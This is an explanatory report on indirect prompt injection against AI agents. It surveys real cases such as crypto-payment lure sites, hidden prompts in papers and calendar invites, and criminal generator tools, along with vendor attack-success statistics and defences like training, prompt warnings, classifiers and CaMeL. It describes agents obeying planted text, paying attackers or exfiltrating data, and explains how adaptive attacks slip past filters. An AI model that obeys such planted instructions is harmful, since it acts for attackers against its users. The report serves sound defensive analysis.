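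Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which planted text worked on a deployed advertising checker. Its researchers can rarely see which planted texts succeed, so they rate each one by what the attacker wanted. They label a text "critical" based on the damage it would do if a model obeyed it.

In July 2026, another security company, Zscaler, reported on two sites aimed at AI agents. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments* describes one that claims to offer a software library for Python programmers. Hidden keywords help the page appear in searches for programming errors. Human visitors see a demand to pay for a developer key. A hidden section gives AI agents step-by-step instructions and code for paying a small licence fee in cryptocurrency.

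Zscaler then tested 26 models in an isolated environment, using an agent with a web browser and a payment tool. The agent was told to help with programming problems and could choose which tools to use. Many companies wouldn't let a coding assistant decide on its own to make payments. Four of the models made the payment: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. The money could have come from another fraud or from the attacker's own transfers. Zscaler found a live attempt and showed that it could work, but had no proof that anyone had lost money to it.

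The sites asked for between $1 and $5. A Zscaler researcher suspects the amounts were meant to fit within an agent's spending limit and avoid a fraud alert. Without an alert, a victim might not notice the loss. Zscaler also linked the attacker to ten code repositories connected with similar sites, some of which demanded payment to settle copyright disputes or download market reports.

### Authors who wrote to the reviewer's AI

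Some of the people who plant instructions are ordinary professionals. Unit 42 mentions job applicants who put "hire me" prompts in their résumés, and cites a July 2025 *Guardian* report about scientists who had apparently hidden text in their papers to get positive reviews.

Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference asks other researchers to review it. Some reviewers now give the file to an AI system, possibly without permission. White text in the file that a human reader can't see may then influence the review. The author is the attacker, and the reviewer is the user whose assistant gets the planted instruction. The attack harms the editors, who receive a misleading review, and other authors competing for the same place.

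An author who hides a prompt in a paper takes a different risk from a scammer with a throwaway website, because the paper carries the author's name and anyone can reveal the hidden text by selecting it or extracting it from the PDF. Some authors may be trying to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules, by hiding a request to include an odd phrase in the review. A hidden request for praise is hard to explain that way.

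In tests with long documents, Liu and colleagues showed that hidden text can raise a paper's rating. Unit 42 lists the real papers containing such text among cases that were mostly minor or anecdotal. To prove that hidden text changed a particular decision, an editor would need to know that the reviewer had used an AI system, and ideally see what it wrote. A reviewer who had broken the rules by using one would have little reason to disclose this.

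### Tools for sale

Criminals are now trying to sell one another tools for these attacks. In July 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported in *Notes from Underground* that it had seen advertisements in closed criminal forums for four kinds of generator, which hide instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

The calendar tool disguises its instructions as a meeting agenda. The victim's calendar adds the event automatically, so an assistant that summarises the week may read it before the victim accepts the invitation. In Proofpoint's example, the text is meant to make the assistant upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. Sellers also plan to put instructions in online advertisements, including in image descriptions. The instructions could then reach an agent on a legitimate website that carries the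 advert.

The PDF tool produces what looks like a normal confidentiality agreement. None of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, flagged a sample, which isn't surprising because the file contains no malicious code. But Proofpoint doubts that an agent would act on one version of the hidden text, because of where the tool puts it in the file.

An advertisement shows that a seller expects buyers, but not that the product works. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and says most reports about prompt injection still come from research and speculation rather than observed attacks. This had not clearly changed by 5 November 2026, when *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still relied on Proofpoint's July findings and noted that they didn't establish widespread use.

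Proofpoint suggests that criminals haven't moved to these attacks in large numbers because tricking people still works very well. A criminal who can get an employee's password with a fake login page has little need to try attacking the employee's AI assistant. Proofpoint expects more criminals to try these attacks as companies deploy more AI agents.

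## How often do the attacks succeed?

The latest published success rates for leading models are low. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), planted instructions succeeded in 0.21% of the company's automated tests on Astra, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts to override the developer's rules by typing to Astra directly succeeded 0.01% of the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 came out the same month. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic reports that it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the new model's system card, the safety document published with it. But the company also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

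Anthropic reported detailed attack success rates in July 2026 for Opus 5 and three slightly older Claude models. The rates range from 0.2% to more than 30% because both the models and the tests differ.

### Attempts, scenarios and tries

Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by learning which attacks work, to test agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in total. Against Opus 5, about 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario.

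That result could appear as a success rate of 0.54% of attempts or 7% of scenarios. All the successful attempts were in the weak scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. A company whose agent does the job in that scenario should plan for a 7.5% success rate.

In the coding tests, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (33%). Either figure could accurately be reported as the success rate, depending on whether one counts attempts or scenarios.

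The number of tries most affects figures that count a scenario as broken after one success. Anthropic's browser tests allow only ten tries per scenario. If each try had an independent 20% chance of success, all ten would fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and the scenario would look safe. Two hundred failures in a row are much better evidence of safety, because even with a 1.5% chance of success per try, they would happen only about 5% of the time.

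OpenAI reports the results of its tests of long jailbreak conversations by the number of tries, *n*, that the attacker gets. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* tries. This standard is stricter than the average over all tries, and the gap widens as *n* grows.

Testers also have to decide which attacks to count. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered, and in the newer scenarios the model always encounters one. This is a fair way to compare models, since a model shouldn't get credit for never opening the hostile page. An attacker on the open web also has to get the model to open the page, so the success rate per published page would be lower.

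In the earlier browser test, attacks on Opus 4.5 without safeguards succeeded 8.0% of the time, while attacks on Opus 4.8 in a newer test succeeded 31.5% of the time. These results don't show that Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable to attack, because the older test used an automated attacker with 100 tries per scenario, while the newer one uses attacks by professional testers with ten tries.

### Four Claude models on four tests

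The table shows results for models that reasoned before acting, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The first column of figures gives the chance of at least one success within 15 tries on a Gray Swan benchmark, and the others give the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 tries | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
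| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Mythos 5 nearly matches Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark but does about as badly as Opus 4.8 in the browser. Attackers reached a 2.6% success rate against it with 15 tries on Gray Swan and 29.7% with only one try in the browser, so the gap is even larger than it looks. Sonnet 5 has the worst Gray Swan result of the four models and the best browser result. Someone using the Gray Swan column to choose a model for a browser agent could easily pick the wrong one.

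It isn't clear why Mythos 5 did so badly in the browser. The browser attacks may use tricks that are rare in the Gray Swan collection, or Mythos 5 may have had less training on hostile web pages. An average over all four tests wouldn't reveal either problem.

Turning off reasoning raised the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 17.44%, but lowered it in the browser from 31.5% to 17.8%. A developer who turns reasoning off to save money therefore can't assume that the published rate for the reasoning model still applies, or predict whether the rate will rise or fall.

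News reports sometimes leave out the conditions under which a success rate was measured. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. That figure is for Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. Without them, attackers succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

### Comparing models from different companies

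The Gray Swan benchmark is the only one of the four tests for which Anthropic also reports results for other companies' models. It has 28 new scenarios in the style of the 2026 competition, in which participants tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or deleting files. Anthropic's results use 1,130 of the participants' attacks, selected because they tended to work on several models.

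| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single try against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, making it more likely to work than 15 tries against Opus 5.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and its own models did best. It tested Claude without extra safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include some. That difference should have helped its rivals. Still, Anthropic helped build the benchmark and chose to report it, so a repeat by a group with no commercial stake would be more convincing.

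Models also tend to look weaker when tested on attacks that were developed against them. Anthropic says its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. OpenAI expected earlier GPT models to do worse than Astra on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts because automated attackers wrote those prompts to beat the earlier models.

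The same problem could affect Anthropic's coding results. Shade developed its attacks against an earlier set of models and then used them on the newest ones. If Opus 4.8 was in the earlier set, part of the fall from 7.03% to 0.56% may have occurred because the attacks suited Opus 4.8 better, rather than because Opus 5 is more resistant.

The 1,130 Gray Swan attacks are also fixed, so nobody revised them after seeing how Opus 5 responded. Anthropic warns that fixed collections can give a false sense of security, and cites Nasr and colleagues, who broke published defences with adaptive attacks. For earlier models, Anthropic also reported a live contest in which people attacked the newest model directly, but in July it was still setting one up for Opus 5.

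### OpenAI's tests put the same models in the opposite order

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own results for the three GPT-5.6 models. Planted instructions succeeded on average 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. These rates are less than a percentage point apart, so they may show only that the models are about equal on OpenAI's tests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol was the most resistant of the three and Luna the least. Luna did more than twice as badly as Sol there, which a buyer could not tell from OpenAI's figures.

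Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had also used to train the model. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by rewarding it for finding text that made a model break higher-priority instructions, then trained GPT-5.6 to resist its attacks. The improvement against GPT-Red was real. One of its techniques, a form of forged reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol.

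OpenAI used the same approach for Astra, so the 0.21% rate needs the same caution. Its jailbreak tests for Astra are more informative because half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, and the attackers in the long conversations were also quite different from those used in training. Astra still did better than earlier models in both kinds of test.

### What repeated tries add up to

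If every try has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Sol, *p* is 0.031 and *n* is 15, so the formula gives about 38%, but Anthropic measured 20.0%. The formula also overestimates the rate for other models. The table includes results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

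| Model | One try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula fails because scenarios, like jailbreak prompts, vary in difficulty, and successes cluster in the weak ones.

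A simplified example fits Sol's figures well. Suppose attacks have a 14% chance of success per try in 22% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average chance per try is 0.22 × 0.14, or 3.1%. After 15 tries, the attacker has probably succeeded in about 90% of the weak scenarios, which is 20% of the total. Further tries would add almost nothing, because the rate could never go above 22%. If every scenario had a 3.1% chance per try instead, 100 tries would raise the rate to 96%.

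Real scenarios must vary more gradually than this, since the rate for Opus 4.5 was still rising between ten and 100 tries. But the Shade results show the clustering can be extreme. If every computer-use scenario had the same 0.54% chance per attempt, 200 attempts at each should have broken about nine of the 14, but Shade broke only one. In coding, the same calculation gives 27 broken scenarios, and Shade broke 13.

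In the browser tests, attackers succeeded about 48 times in 1,290 attempts on Opus 5. All of the successes were in 11 scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts succeeded. An attacker therefore gains far more by finding one of those scenarios than by persisting with the others.

The clustering also makes it hard to estimate the number of victims from a test result. Anthropic points out that one instruction planted on a public page can affect any agent that reads the page. If 10,000 agents read it and all are the same product doing the same job, they are effectively in the same scenario. At the 7.5% rate in the weak computer-use scenario, 750 of them would be victims, while in one of the strong scenarios there might be none. A rate of 0.2% would suggest about 20 victims in either case.

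Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests exaggerate the danger because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is reasonable for attacks on one company's private agent, but less reassuring for a widely sold product, because anyone can buy a copy to practise on.

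A success rate also doesn't measure how much damage each success does. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack Vendy, an agent running a vending machine in one of its offices. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red persuaded Vendy to cancel someone else's order, charge less, and price an item worth over $100 at 50 cents. An office can absorb a few such losses, but the same success rate would be much more serious in an agent that pays suppliers.

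### INFUSE and the older models

Many companies don't use the newest and most expensive models. Nguyen and colleagues tested a wider range of models with INFUSE, the set of tests in which guard models built for chat performed poorly. Their 19 models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and small Llama models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The benchmark has 40 tasks that a programmer might give an agent, such as fixing an error or deploying an application. The agent works in an isolated environment and can run one command per turn. The benchmark combines these tasks with 56 attacks designed to steal or alter data, gain extra privileges, disable protections or bring in untrusted software. In one example, a comment in a script contains an instruction to upload a private key that gives access to other machines.

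The planted text can be in a file's name or contents, a settings file, an archive or the output of a command. The agent probably has to read these to do its job, so it can't avoid the attack by working carefully. The researchers ran each compatible combination of task and attack once per model, for 26,220 runs without a defence.

GPT-4o mini read the record of each run and judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Merely noticing or quoting the text didn't count. Separately, ordinary code checked for concrete results, such as a changed login file or a request to the attacker's server. The average success rate was 19.6% according to GPT-4o mini and 15.4% according to the code.

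| Model | Success rate, judge | Success rate, code | User's task completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 42.5% |
| Average of all 19 models | 19.6% | 15.4% | 51.3% |

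GPT-5 often treated the planted instruction as a legitimate step towards the user's goal, carried it out, and then finished the work. This shows how a capable agent can be dangerous, since a user who checked only whether the work was done would usually have been satisfied.

About 80% of the attacks failed, but no model refused in more than 1.0% of runs, so most failures didn't involve an agent openly rejecting the instruction. Some agents probably ignored it, while others never reached it or couldn't carry it out. An attack that failed because the agent was incompetent might succeed against a more capable version of the agent.

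Newer or larger models weren't consistently safer. Across models, attack success rates had only a weak negative correlation (−0.28) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They correlated more strongly (about 0.50) with how many steps a model typically took on the same tasks without an attack. That correlation disappeared when comparing runs by the same model, so something about the models that take more steps must be involved, other than the extra hostile text they might see in longer runs.

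### How far to trust the 19.6%

The average gives each model equal weight, even though Gemini 3 Flash Preview had only 94 runs and some others had nearly 2,000. Weighting the models by their number of runs makes little difference, giving 19.2%. The age of the models matters more, because several were already obsolete when the researchers published their results, and the 19 don't include Opus 5, GPT-5.6 or Astra.

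Another weakness is the judge, GPT-4o mini, which tended to miss successful attacks, so the true average may be higher than 19.6%. Nguyen and colleagues compared its verdicts, and those of a committee of three models, with the verdicts of people who didn't know what the models had decided. They measured agreement with κ, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. GPT-4o mini scored only 0.53, while the committee scored 0.92.

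The two scoring methods can also give very different results for a single model. For most models the judge counted more successes than the code, but for Sonnet 4.6 the code found signs of a successful attack more than three times as often as the judge did. Some of those could be false alarms, if ordinary work on a task left the same traces. But the researchers warn against treating Sonnet's 3.2% as a sign of resistance, because each run had a spending limit and many of Sonnet's runs hit it and stopped early. This also helps to explain why Sonnet finished fewer of the users' tasks.

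All these rates are for Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple software that connected the models to the command line. To see how much the software mattered, the researchers reran 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents, with the same models and tasks. Only 102 of the attacks (22.4%) succeeded again.

This result doesn't show that those products block 78% of attacks, because the researchers replayed only attacks that had succeeded once, and some of those would have failed on a second run even with the original software. The models also seem to have struggled with the unfamiliar tools. GPT-4o mini completed only 20.5% of the users' tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, so it may also have been unable to carry out some of the attackers' instructions. A fair comparison would also replay the same cases in Mini-SWE-Agent.

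The choice of tasks can change the result even more than the choice of software. When Nguyen and colleagues tested guard models, they chose tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time, about three times the rate for the full benchmark. The choice made sense because a defence makes no difference where attacks already fail, but it also means that 58.2% is not the typical risk.

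### What developers disclose

Companies choose which of these figures to publish. When Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini 3 models were current, VentureBeat compared what four companies had disclosed about prompt injection.

| Developer and models | Published prompt injection tests | Results for repeated tries |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | Yes |
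| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors, using known attacks | No |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None | No |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks | No |

OpenAI has since published much more. On 3 August 2026, it added separate results for direct and indirect attacks to the GPT-5.6 system card. The Astra card includes both sets of results, an outside evaluation by Gray Swan, and data on how jailbreak results change with the attacker's budget.

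A single success rate can hide large differences between attacks. VentureBeat reported that when Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools, tried to jailbreak GPT-5.2, its success rate rose from 4.3% at the start to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's system card for the model had no equivalent figures.

Changes to the tests make progress hard to track. Anthropic stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored close to perfect for several releases. OpenAI dropped its connector test and one other for the same reason. Such tests no longer help compare new models, but once they are dropped, later models have no scores to compare with earlier ones. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may not match what it published at launch.

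Publishing an attack success rate can bring a developer bad publicity. VentureBeat built an article around the 31% browser rate for Opus 4.8, which was available only because Anthropic had measured and published it. Google had published no injection rate for Gemini 3 for a reporter to cite. A missing figure is not evidence that a model is safe, so a buyer can ask the developer for one, along with the number of tries, the number of scenarios and the safeguards in use.

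## Which defences hold up, and at what cost?

A developer can train or instruct a model to resist planted instructions, add checks around it, or limit what it can do after an attacker has misled it. Published tests of all three approaches often report attack success rates near zero, but many of those tests used a fixed list of attacks not adapted to the defence. Some defences achieved low rates partly by blocking the agent's legitimate work.

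### Training the model to rank its instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to prioritise the system prompt over the user's messages, and both over tool results, when instructions conflict. Ordinary instruction tuning lacks examples of instructions in documents that the model should ignore, and this training adds them.

StruQ uses reserved markers to divide the input into an instruction part and a data part, and trains the model to follow instructions only in the instruction part. Its successor, SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of answers to the same input. One answer does the user's task and the other obeys an instruction planted in the data, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second.

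Nguyen and colleagues compared two MetaSecAlign models, which use this method, with the Llama models they came from. They tested each model with 20 attacks on 20 command-line tasks. Training cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger Llama model started out slightly more vulnerable, so its lower final rate must come from the training.

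These attacks were fixed in advance, and defences can face much harder conditions. When Liu and colleagues planted a paragraph in full-length research papers, it still influenced the smaller MetaSecAlign model most of the time.

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. It shows Claude simulated web pages containing planted instructions and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. The model may then learn to treat every instruction in a document as suspicious, including harmless ones. In a small Llama model, He and colleagues saw a similar effect, with the model finishing far fewer harmless tasks after training.

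### Warnings and markers in the prompt

Most companies can't retrain the model they use, but they can change its prompt. Nguyen and colleagues tested three such changes on the INFUSE tasks where agents were most vulnerable. The table shows the share of runs in which the planted instruction influenced the agent, averaged across five models.

| Change to the prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
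| None | 58.2% |
| Another model rewords outside text in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Labels mark where each piece of outside text begins and ends | 25.7% |
| Warnings tell the agent to follow only the user's task | 14.3% |

The warnings worked best. The software put the user's task in brackets, added an instruction to follow nothing else, and repeated a short reminder after every file or command output the agent read. The repetition may matter because a rule given at the start gets further from the text the agent is reading as the session goes on.

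Rewording was less reliable, and attacks on two of the five models succeeded slightly more often with it. A model that rewrites an instruction in neutral language may keep the attacker's request but remove the aggressive tone that could have helped the agent detect the attack.

The warnings' effect on useful work varied by model. With them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of its users' tasks, presumably because it spent less time on the attacker's, while Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 points fewer. A developer therefore has to test the warnings on the model they use, with harmless tasks as well as attacks.

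The comparison is inexact. For four of the five models, the defended runs covered only seven of the ten tasks, and for three of those four the undefended runs covered all ten. Those seven were generally easier to attack, so the mismatch probably makes the warnings look slightly weaker than they were. A larger problem is that the attackers didn't change their text after the warnings appeared.

### Attackers who know about the defence

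In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published tests of 12 defences against attackers who could adapt. The defences included StruQ, MetaSecAlign, circuit breakers and spotlighting, which marks outside text and tells the model to treat it differently from the user's request.

Each attack was a loop in which the attacker tried some text on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write the next attempt. The researchers had four ways to produce new attempts: calculating changes from the model's internal parameters, training another language model with reinforcement learning, running a search that kept and varied the best attempts, and holding an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they picked the method they expected to work best.

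None of the 12 defences proved robust. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of them, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, had both limited the fixed attacks in AgentDojo to success rates as low as 1%. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in the competition also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

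Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, but planted text can present the attacker's task as a step the agent must complete before it can fulfil that request. An agent that accepts this claim can carry out the attacker's task while still treating the user's request as its goal. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with prompt-based defences and the kinds that worked without them.

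The researchers gave the attackers a lot of computing power to test whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They also tested different defences on different tasks. The results therefore can't be used to rank the defences or to estimate how hard they would be to beat for a criminal with one chance to send an email. They do show that a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

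### Checking what comes in and what goes out

In products with "auto mode", Anthropic uses probes to check tool results for planted instructions and a separate classifier to block dangerous tool calls the model proposes.

Anthropic reports results with and without these checks. All the models in the table reasoned before acting. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

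| Test and model | Extra checks | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude Opus 5 | Probes | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.8 | Probes | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Claude Mythos 5 | Probes | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.41%, 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Claude Opus 5 | Probes | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, Claude Opus 4.8 | Probes | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
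| Browser, Claude Opus 5 | Probes and action classifier | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Claude Opus 4.8 | Probes and action classifier | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |

Probes alone reduced the rate by about two thirds for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but hardly at all for Mythos 5. In computer use, about seven of the 200 attempts (3.5%) still succeeded in the one scenario where Opus 5 was weak.

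In the browser test, attackers succeeded about 406 times in 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 without the checks, and once with both checks. Opus 4.8 was easy to hijack on its own but did almost as well as Opus 5 once it had auto mode, so the checks must have provided most of the protection in this test.

Similar checks can also do very little. In Anthropic's published browser tests of Opus 4.5, the company's original safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%, which Anthropic still called a meaningful risk.

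Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode has to beat the probes and the classifier independently. If each missed 10% of attacks, the share getting past both would be 1% if their errors were unrelated and 10% if they missed exactly the same attacks. Planted text that reads like an ordinary business request might cause related errors, because the probes could miss the harmless-looking text and the classifier could miss the routine-looking action that follows. In EchoLeak, one email got past three separate protections in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

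The results also don't include how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked, so a buyer can't tell how much less work gets finished with the protection on.

### What a zero can show

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the browser tests with auto mode on. This is good evidence that similar attacks on similar tasks rarely succeed, but it doesn't prove that they never do.

Suppose an attacker has the same chance *p* of success in each of *n* independent trials. The largest value of *p* that would still give no successes at least 5% of the time is

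*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. With 1,290 attempts, the limit is 0.23%. But attempts in the same scenario aren't independent, since nearly all of an attacker's successes tend to come from a few weak scenarios. Counting each scenario as one trial gives *n* = 129 and a limit of about 2.3%. In other words, as many as one in 43 tasks of this kind could be open to an attacker with ten tries, and a test of this size could still plausibly miss them all.

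Even that calculation assumes the 129 scenarios are a random sample of what users do, and that real attackers write similar text. Anthropic describes its attackers as people who refine their text by interacting with the model, but doesn't say whether they could also practise against auto mode, which would be a harder test of the two checks.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that pauses an agent after each tool result and reruns its next decision with a cleaned copy of the outside text. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, the outside text probably caused it, so the software cleans that text, revises the action and lets the agent continue. No attack succeeded in the paper's main tests on AgentDojo, which covered three families of attack and three models. The agents still completed an average of 76.1% of users' tasks under attack, and the software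 raised false alarms in 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless cases.

The method is a better test than checking whether text looks hostile, but its result is sometimes ambiguous. If a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list, the correct actions also depend on the outside text. The software then still has to solve the original problem of separating genuine instructions from planted ones.

### AutoDojo and the price of filtering

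Nasr and colleagues used powerful attackers, partly relying on people, so repeating their tests for every new defence would be expensive. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built a cheaper automated attacker that could run against many defences. The attacker is not told which defence the agent has, only how many times each planted text succeeded. In each round, a language model uses the results so far to write one new version. The main tests allow six rounds.

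The researchers tested ten defences on AgentDojo, using 389 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. The table shows results for four of them on agents running GPT-4o mini, an old model. Without a defence, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 0.0% | 28.0% |
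| ProtectAI | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove planted instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Plans the agent's actions and checks each one against the plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard had a perfect score against fixed attacks but failed in more than a quarter of cases against AutoDojo's. In one of those cases, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill from a file. The fixed attack was a direct order to the agent, and PIGuard removed most of it. AutoDojo's version looked like part of the bill and changed the payment details. No sentence in it read as an instruction, so PIGuard did not remove it and the agent paid the attacker.

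Filters also deleted text that the agents needed. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the number of harmless tasks agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model in the main tests. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a stronger model, PIGuard reduced the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and AutoDojo still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

A defence can look effective because the model already resists the attack. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have appeared to work. A vendor's test should therefore always include the same model without the product.

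How the user words a request also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user stated the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user left the action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, built from four user requests. On a second set of tasks, two groups showed the same pattern, but a third didn't.

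A plausible reason for the difference is that when a user asks the agent to do what a document says, planted text can be just another item in the document. Users who want protection can give exact instructions, but this makes the agent much less convenient.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

A third approach is to limit the harm an attacker can do when the model obeys them, as it sometimes will. The oldest version is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. If Marvin only summarises email, its developer can give it a tool for reading messages and none for sending or deleting them. A hostile email could then spoil the summary but couldn't make Marvin forward the mailbox.

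Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private information, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Marvin has all three. Removing any one stops the theft, but the ways to send information out can be hard to spot. In EchoLeak, loading an image was enough to carry data to an outside server, without Copilot having to send an email.

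Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, extends the idea beyond theft. Within one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these things: process untrustworthy input, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, a person should supervise it. The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, though an agent with only two of these abilities can still do harm. For example, an agent with no private data that reads strangers' comments and edits a public website could publish whatever a stranger wrote.

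Supervision often means asking the user to approve each important action. This works when the request shows the details that matter, such as the recipient and contents of an email. It works less well when requests are frequent. Suppose a user receives 50 approval requests a day, and one request a month results from an attack. The user would have to notice one bad request among about 1,500, most of which look the same.

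*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) turns these habits into the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. An agent can achieve this by fixing its list of actions before it reads anything from outside. Another way is to let the model choose only from a short menu of safe actions, as the airline's chatbot might choose between showing a booking and opening a refund form.

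These designs are deliberately less flexible. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to build such limits into an agent that can still handle varied requests. It starts from a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a separate model reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and gives a short example.

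A user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in the office's general chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm. A privileged model reads this request but none of the channel's messages. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, to read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send him the message.

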